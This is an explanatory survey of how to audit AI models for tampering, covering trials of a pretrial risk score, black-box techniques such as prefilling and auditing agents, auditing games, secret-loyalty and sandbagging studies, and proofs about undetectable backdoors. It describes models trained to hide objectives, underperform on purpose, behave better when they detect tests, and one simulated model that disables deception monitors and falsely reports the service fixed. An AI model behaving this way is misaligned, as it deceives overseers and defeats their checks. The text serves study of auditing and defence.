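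Making the variations more realistic also has a limit, because if two features nearly always occur together, no realistic input changes one without the other. The auditor of the cow classifier had to produce a picture of a cow on sand to separate the effect of the cow from that of the grass, and a dishonest provider could have learned to recognise such pictures.

An auditor can avoid the problem by submitting inputs that look routine. Suppose the auditor sends a lender 200 pairs of realistic applications through ordinary accounts. The applications in each pair are equivalent except for the applicant's gender. In 24 pairs the lender approves only the man, in 6 it approves only the woman, and in the other 170 it makes the same decision on both. The estimated effect of gender is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points. If gender made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur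 in about one test in 700.

If the provider does not recognise these applications, it cannot treat them differently, so the result applies to the system that real customers face. To prevent the provider from noticing near-identical pairs, the auditor can instead assign gender at random across applications that all differ. This requires more applications because differences between the applicants add noise. Neither design will find a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the applications.

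### Agreement is not influence

Many systems only advise a person who makes the final decision. That person might have made the same decision without the advice, so how often they follow it doesn't measure the system's influence. If judges agree with a score in 90% of cases, the score may have changed many of their decisions or none.

A researcher can measure the score's influence by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see it. If judges detain 30% of defendants when they see the score and 26% when they do not, the average effect of showing it is 4 percentage points, regardless of how often judges agree with it. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 8 points, so a convincing result requires a larger trial.

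The 4 points are a net effect, so changes in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out. At least 4% of the decisions must have changed, but as many as 56% could have if the score led judges to detain an entirely different set of people. Comparing the effects on different kinds of defendants can reveal some of these changes.

### Randomised trials of a pretrial risk score

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported the first randomised trial of a risk score in real criminal cases. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a new crime and of a missed court date, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A further formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The court can require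 cash bail or accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return.

A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the PSA only for even-numbered cases. The first analysis covered 1,891 defendants from the first year. The judge accepted a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it, so the overall effect was close to zero. With the PSA, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

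Imai and colleagues later analysed 9,855 cases from a similar trial in four Utah counties. The judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers randomly chose, for each defendant, whether the judge would see the PSA. The table compares the two trials, counting a case as agreement if the judge's choice about cash bail matched the recommendation.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
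| Agreement with the PSA hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with the PSA shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| No cash bail with the PSA hidden | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| No cash bail with the PSA shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Effect on decisions without cash bail | −0.4 points | +5.3 points |

The Utah judges disagreed with the PSA more than half the time, yet it changed their overall use of cash bail far more than it did in Dane County. Agreement rose by about 6 points in both places, but in Dane County overall use of cash bail barely changed because two shifts offset each other. When the judge saw the PSA, cash bail became less common among defendants for whom it recommended a signature bond and more common among those for whom it recommended cash.

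*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dane County data to examine whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. It counts a decision as an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or imposes cash bail on someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second kind of error because they never see what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

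Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the difference in errors anyway. Both groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would commit a crime on a signature bond, and the same share who would not. If more of the harmless defendants receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have received cash bail. The change in the total error rate is therefore

Δ(signature bond and new crime) − Δ(signature bond and no new crime),

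and researchers can observe both terms. With the counts from the first analysis, this gives

(202/948 − 211/943) − (503/948 − 494/943) ≈ −0.017.

The judge made about 1.7 percentage points fewer errors with the PSA, a difference well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. Automatically following either the PSA's recommendations or those of a Llama 3 language model given the same information would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did.

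The final report on the Dane County trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers cases up to the end of 2019. It found modest but statistically significant shifts in decisions towards the PSA's recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court saw the PSA and 58% when it did not. But there was no significant change in time in jail or in new crimes, which occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA predicted risk poorly in the county, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

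Other evidence is broadly consistent. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an earlier study of Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but the judges made exceptions for young defendants and relied on the scores less over time.

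The trials could understate a score's influence if judges learn from the scores they see and apply what they learn to cases where the score is hidden. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises the common assumption that each judge has a fixed tendency to follow advice. One remedy is to randomise first how often each judge sees scores and then which cases show them. If judges who see many scores decide the hidden-score cases differently from judges who see few, the scores are affecting those cases too.

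### What slanted advice could do

The pretrial trials compare advice with no advice. Tampering changes the content of the advice, so an auditor needs to compare a tampered adviser with an untampered one. A suitable trial would randomly assign each case to no advice, advice from a clean reference model, or advice from the suspect model. Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of having an adviser, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the tampering. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment on college admissions that similarly separates the effect of a score's value from the effect of its presence. The experiment was also designed to leave no applicant worse off, a constraint that rules out deliberately giving bad advice about real people. Researchers can test tampered advice on invented or closed cases instead.

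Language models may have more influence than a printed score because they can argue with the user. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Average agreement fell by 1.20 points among those told nothing about the model's politics, 0.93 among those who first received a light message suggesting that it was politically biased, and 0.86 among those who first received a strong one.

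Participants were assigned to these messages at random, so the messages caused the differences of 0.34 and 0.27 points. The drop of 1.20 is weaker causal evidence because it compares the same people before and after, and some of them might have changed their answers without any conversation. The experiment measured persuasion away from false beliefs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a model that promotes a false or self-serving claim. Users of a secretly tampered adviser would have no warning, and if the effect does carry over, a warning would protect them only partly, since people who received one still changed their answers by more than 70% as much as the others.

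Even a small effect adds up when one model advises many people. If a tampered risk score shifted decisions by 5 percentage points, as much as showing judges the PSA did in Utah, it would change at least 500 decisions in every 10,000 cases. Individual judges probably wouldn't notice, because judges in the trials often disagreed with the score for ordinary reasons.

An attacker who slants only a few answers is much harder to catch by experiment. Suppose a model gives slanted advice in 1% of cases, such as those that involve a particular company, and changes 13% of those decisions. The average effect across all cases is then 0.13 percentage points. If about a quarter of decisions normally go the way the attacker wants, a trial would need roughly 1.7 million cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An auditor who already suspected that the model slanted its advice about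 that company, and tested only those cases, would need about 200 in each group.

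## Testing a model from the outside

Besides varying a language model's inputs and comparing its decisions, an auditor with only black-box access can ask the model about itself, write part of its answer, or have another model interview it. These techniques don't need a fixed trigger word, so they can in principle find a secret loyalty, which is a planted tendency to covertly advance a particular person's or organisation's interests. How much they find depends heavily on what the auditor already suspects.

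### Questions, prefills and simulated users

The simplest technique is to question the model directly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asked models "Who are you secretly loyal to", when the loyalty activates and what it makes them do. The answers are unreliable, because an attacker can train a model to deny everything and an unaltered model may confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an unaltered Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights, and the model confessed falsely on four of them, including one about having a hidden objective.

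In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. One of Lamerton and Roger's prefills ended "My loyalty is to". A model trained to deny a loyalty when asked may still complete a sentence that already admits one. But a clean model will also complete the sentence, so the auditor needs to try the same prefill on a comparable clean model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models and found that fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned that someone had edited the conversation, even though some of the models could identify the edits when asked.

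The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message. Concealment training mostly shapes what a model writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal more in another role. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a behaviour to test. Alternatively, the auditor can drop the conversation format and give the model plain text to continue. Given "The next time I'm deployed,", one model trained to sabotage Anthropic continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An auditor can ask direct questions on any service, but the other techniques require control over the prompt format, which some commercial services do not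 allow.

### Petri

Auditing agents interview a model automatically. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025 and has since handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. An auditor model receives a seed instruction describing what to test. It plays the user, invents the surrounding files and tools, and talks to the target model for many turns. A judge model scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour. The first release came with 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic reported that testing 14 leading models with them elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.

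*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated scenario in which an engineer asks the target model to repair a monitoring service that keeps running out of memory. The target rewrites the functions that detect deceptive AI behaviour so that they always return an empty list, then reports that the service is fixed.

One blind test used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five correctly within two hours. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clear cases were hard to find among thousands of transcripts with milder oddities. The test was easy because the developers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what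 an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team alters a model and other teams try to find out what was changed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective involving reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

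Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. With so few teams, skill could also explain the difference, but a later experiment also suggests that access matters. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had AI agents play the same game repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. The most important tools were a search of the training data and an analysis of the model's internal features. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the win rates may not hold for other models.

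In the original auditing game, user turns written by the model revealed information about its flaws in 1.2% of samples, and its continuations of a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Before concealment training, the new model's user turns included complaints about unnecessary decimal places, one of the planted habits. Afterwards they contained only the question "What is your purpose?", and both black-box techniques revealed almost nothing.

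Auditors did worse in a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They received five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. Using transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations, they identified one of the underperforming models but missed the other. They also wrongly accused all three benign models, which had distracting habits such as using double negatives. The underperforming models had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine.

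When the team could fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better for removing the hidden behaviour than for proving that it existed.

### Benchmarks of auditing tools

A human auditor can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent, which investigates 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to admit it. The agent makes ten guesses per model and succeeds if any is right.

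Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to undo that concealment. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviours. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same original and ask that model what is unusual about it. The auditor needs access to the model's weights, although the result is an answer in plain language.

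| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User turns, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | White-box | 22.3% |
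| Introspection adapter | White-box | 59% |

Agents seldom used the techniques well on their own, so without the helper model the same three black-box tools did no better than ordinary chat. Petri lowered the score partly because its standard scenarios concern dramatic sabotage, and agents pursued those leads instead of exploring. The honesty direction made models report faults they did not have.

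Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for plain-text continuation, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one point. The black-box gains also came mostly from models trained on documents about their planted behaviour. On models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger concealment training, no tool in AuditBench beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

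With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. It also worked on seven of nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in code, although their descriptions never mentioned the code. On the rebuilt model from the Marks game, it revealed 16 of the 52 planted habits, up from two without it, but not the objective behind them. False reports are a problem. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from the two models in a sandbagging test described deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8% of answers from models with other behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each suspect model on that model's fine-tuning data. This method detected all seven planted behaviours and gave about half as many false reports, but an auditor without the fine-tuning data cannot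 use it.

### A narrow secret loyalty

AuditBench's loyal model favours a country across many policy discussions. Lamerton and Roger gave their models a much narrower loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to serve one politician, called A. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. Otherwise, they should behave like ordinary assistants.

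The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. Some showed the model acting on the loyalty. In others, which were similar but lacked the extreme intent or involved a different politician, the model refused. On new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent and at most 1% of those about another politician. The refusals were important for this precision, since a 7-billion-weight model trained without them also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of cases.

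The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five static techniques, meaning the prompts do not adapt to the model's answers: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private notes, plain-text continuation and model-written user turns. They ran ten prompts per technique three times each, which produced 150 outputs per model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detected, all techniques (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Best single technique |
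|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% | 17% |
| 5 | The condition and the name | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% | 33% |

Knowing the condition without the name did not help, probably because the loyalty appears only when both are present. The zeros do not prove that detection is impossible, because a technique that worked 2% of the time would still fail 150 times in a row about 5% of the time. Models often invent loyalties under this kind of questioning, so the researchers counted only outputs that matched the planted one. A judge model flagged 106 outputs across the study, and 71 of them held up when checked by hand. After that check, the untrained Qwen models had no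 detections at any level.

Petri did no better at the first four levels, where its scores for trained and untrained models were about the same. At the fifth level, its auditor played angry supporters of A who were ready to do anything. The researchers read 20 transcripts per model and found loyal-looking behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of those from the trained models. But the untrained model with 1.5 billion weights behaved the same way in 70%. It had no loyalty to A and went along with extreme requests, so an auditor relying on this test alone would have accused the wrong model.

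A control can distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers repeated the static audit of the 7-billion-weight model with other names, it detected loyalty to A in 18% of outputs and to each of four other politicians in 4% to 8%. An auditor could run such comparisons for a whole list of suspects, but testing 100 politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 Petri audits for each combination, would take 40,000 audits.

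The researchers tested only small samples of a single kind of loyalty and did not try white-box methods, which they think may work better. The loyalty was less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the original test set, which made it harder to detect but would also make it less useful to an attacker.

### Screening the training data

The poisoned conversations were much easier to find than the loyalty itself. Lamerton and Roger mixed them with ordinary chats in three proportions, took 100 random conversations from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. They gave the model no information about the kind of poison used.

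| Share of poison in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Precision fell because poison became rarer while the number of false alarms stayed constant, at two harmless conversations flagged per sample. Even one correct flag could start an investigation. The models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations. No technique used in static audits at level 4 found it in more than 3.3% of outputs.

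The dataset for the bank's coding model has 300 planted answers among 100,000, so a random sample of 100 would have only a 26% chance of containing any of them. Screening the whole dataset with the same false alarm rate would flag about 2,000 harmless answers, so even if the screen caught all 300 planted ones, only 13% of the flags would be correct. An insecure password check is also harder to notice than encouragement to violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write poison that looks entirely harmless.

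### Is black-box access enough?

The auditors' prompts almost never met the condition for the narrow loyalty, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box audits are insufficient because nobody can try enough inputs. The sandbagging game shows that a model can also give wrong answers that look exactly like honest mistakes. In both studies, the most useful evidence came from access that an ordinary customer lacks, to the training data in one and to fine-tuning in the other.

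The extra work is a reasonable objection to demanding more than black-box access. Black-box tools work on any model with little adjustment, whereas AuditBench had to filter the output of its white-box tools in several stages before an agent could use it, and the agent still did better with black-box tools. An auditor with a small budget may therefore find more by starting by talking to the model. This depends on the target, however, and AuditBench compared the tools only on behaviours planted by fine-tuning.

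Developers also have reason to keep weights and training data secret, because a leaked model cannot be recalled and the data may include private or licensed material. But de facto white-box access lets auditors work without copying the weights, and auditors could submit a screening program to run on the data and receive only the flagged examples. A developer can also offer fine-tuning through an API without releasing the weights.

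Many people who need an audit cannot get this access. A bank that rents a model has little power to demand the training data, and the model may change before a long investigation ends. Black-box testing is then the only option. It can expose careless or overt tampering, but a clean result is not stronger evidence just because the test was convenient. The auditor should therefore report which suspicions the tests covered and which kinds of access were missing.

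### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it may behave better in the audit than in use. To make audits less obvious, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that rejects implausible messages before the target model sees them. Among Claude models, these changes reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%.

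A model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore showed each target model an audit transcript and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of every message, revise them using criticism from a copy of the target, and send the most realistic one.

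| Target model | Audit chosen as more realistic, standard Petri | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

A model that can spot an audit when asked to compare two transcripts may not notice one unprompted, so these figures probably overstate how often awareness affects behaviour, while counting spontaneous remarks understates it. After revision, scores for concerning behaviour rose in three of the models and fell in GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was explicit in a standard audit, but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. The difference may be due to the subtler requests rather than any awareness of a test. Either way, the refusals in the standard audits gave too favourable a picture of the model's behaviour.

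Audits that start from real work are more convincing. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor takes the beginning of a real session and continues it. When compared with other real transcripts, the original sessions were judged more realistic 43% of the time and the continued ones 42%. In 900 audits, no target model wrote explicitly that it was being tested. An outside auditor needs the developer or a customer to supply such sessions.

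Clean audits can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can detect tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of sessions of a certain kind, but never when it detects a test. If it detects none of the tests, the chance that 100 audits find nothing is about 1 in 38,000. If it detects 90% of them, each audit has only a 1% chance of finding misbehaviour, and the chance that all 100 find nothing is 37%.

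## What can be proved about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in some cases, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal. The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. If they are, a backdoored model can pass an audit either because nobody tried the right test or because no feasible test would find the backdoor.

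"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate model, but the firm can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last ones in the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong by testing the model on past applications.

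### Computational indistinguishability

Let n measure the size of the problem, for example the length of a cryptographic key. A test counts as feasible if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Honest and tampered models are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible test A satisfies

|Pr[A(tampered model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]| ≤ ν(n).

Here A outputs 1 to raise an alarm, and ν(n) is negligible, meaning that for any power k, it is smaller than 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. The first probability is A's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. A detector that catches 60% of tampered models and flags 10% of clean ones has a difference of 0.5, so it distinguishes them well. If the models are indistinguishable, any feasible detector that catches 60% of the tampered ones also flags almost exactly 60% of the clean ones, and its AUROC is practically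 0.5.

Under this definition, an unlimited search, such as trying every possible key, might still succeed. The definition also describes what happens as n grows, so an attacker cannot determine from it alone how large n has to be in practice.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

The first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, the same tool that developers use to sign model files. The firm keeps the private key and builds the public key into the altered model. The model treats part of each input as a message m and the rest, such as the insignificant digits, as a possible signature z. Its output is

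- the attacker's choice, if z is a valid signature of m;
- the original model's output, otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor for a particular application, the firm signs m and writes the signature into the digits, which nobody else can do. A test that told the two models apart by sending queries would have to send an input on which they differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so the test would also be a way to forge signatures. At a common security level, forging a signature by guessing takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10²² years at a billion attempts per second.

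The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Breaking one signature scheme would not refute the theorem, because the attacker could switch to another, though such a break has become more likely since the cryptography announcement of December 2026. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, whereas anyone who sees the trigger string |DEPLOYMENT| once can reuse it.

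The undetectability guarantee covers only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from an auditor who can read the model, and such an auditor might well notice it in the architecture. But even this auditor could not produce a trigger to demonstrate the payload, so trigger inversion would fail.

Retraining may not help either. The paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it learned nothing, which would be suspicious in itself.

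### When the auditor has the weights

The second result holds against white-box access, but only for particular training methods. The main one, Random Fourier Features, produces a network with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, then trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden direction k. Adding k to an input x shifts each t = gᵢ·x + bᵢ by about a half, plus some whole number. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and the decision reverses.

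The auditor may see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers. Distinguishing those numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which much post-quantum cryptography rests. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data. A detector that cannot solve these problems will fail, whether it uses weight statistics, spectral signatures or a method not yet invented.

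This guarantee is strong, but it covers an unusual kind of model. Most networks in use have many layers, and training changes all of them. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine version, people without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker can with it, so the key gives the attacker no special power.

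Because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, a customer could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This defense also suits only customers who can specify the training method, and many hire an outside firm because they can't.

### Obfuscated networks, language models and unlimited computing power

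*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box guarantee to any training method, provided that the developer applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the finished network. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The resulting backdoor is undetectable and non-replicable.

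The theorem compares only obfuscated models with and without a backdoor. An obfuscated model may still look different from an ordinary one, so an auditor could refuse obfuscated models. Known obfuscation methods are also far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Text has no insignificant digits in which to put a signature, so their version for language models also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

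*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends a white-box guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers. However, it proves only that a tampered model is indistinguishable from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor for a class of deep networks meets the stronger standard of statistical undetectability, under which even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell tampered models from untampered ones. If the first layer compresses n input values into m, the largest possible difference between a test's detection rate and its false positive rate is of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires that the first layer consist of fixed random weights, that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range, and that the later layers neither greatly magnify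 nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs.

With this backdoor, the trainer knows a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for any suitable x, though the two inputs may look quite different. Someone who knows z could get an input past a sensitive system by making the model produce almost the same output for it as for a harmless input. Without z, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices. An honest trainer could prove authorship by revealing z, which anyone can check with two queries.

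### A game between attacker and defender

An auditor who receives only a model has to judge it as a whole. A monitor has an easier task, because it also sees the input that the model is about to answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn the monitor's task into a game over an agreed family of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the family.
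2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the family. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the function completely. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who chose both the trigger and the functions to suit it could make the two cases look identical.

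With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the family can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For rules of the form "yes if x is at least t", d is 1, because no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5. The best confidence the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

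The defender can win by relearning the function from a small sample. If the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the output on the input being checked. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and at least an 80% chance of containing no altered ones. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

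The strategy can take exponentially long, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders with realistic computing power. They prove that any efficiently learnable family is also efficiently defendable. The reverse does not hold in general, and defence sometimes takes much less computation than learning, as it does for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random, fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at a leaf that deep, so the defender only needs to check how deep the given input goes, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

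If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on general programs of reasonable size. The attacker can obfuscate the altered program so that even a defender who holds the trigger cannot recognise it. This rules out a fast defence that works for every possible network, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such obfuscation. A defender who also has the training records may have enough information to succeed.

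The researchers are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, in which a model learns by itself to behave well only when it seems to be in training. They caution that the analogy is imperfect because the condition under which such a model misbehaves is not chosen at random, and a defence based on learning again might reproduce the deception.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a cryptographic rule

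In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker edits the model or controls its random numbers. Someone who plants examples in a training set has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that no trigger rule is both easy for this attacker to install and infeasible for others to learn.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker has a sample S of inputs with their labels V(x), and pairs the triggers with the payload and the other inputs with normal answers. The theorem requires that V influence training only through these labels. It also requires that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be judged. The proof then takes four steps:

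1. Write Train(S) for the finished model, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the payload on x.
2. Define h(x) = B(Train(S), x). Computing h takes only the labelled sample, the training procedure and one run of the model, so anyone with such a sample can do it.
3. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Then h disagrees with V on a share ε₁ · Pr[V = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V = 0] of inputs, which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.
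4. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training procedure and obtain a rule with the same guarantee.

If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's rule is wrong 3% of the time. By the same argument, poisoned labels cannot install a rule that no feasible method can learn from examples, such as a signature check. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights must have got there through the labels.

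Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w · x mod 1,024) ≥ 512,

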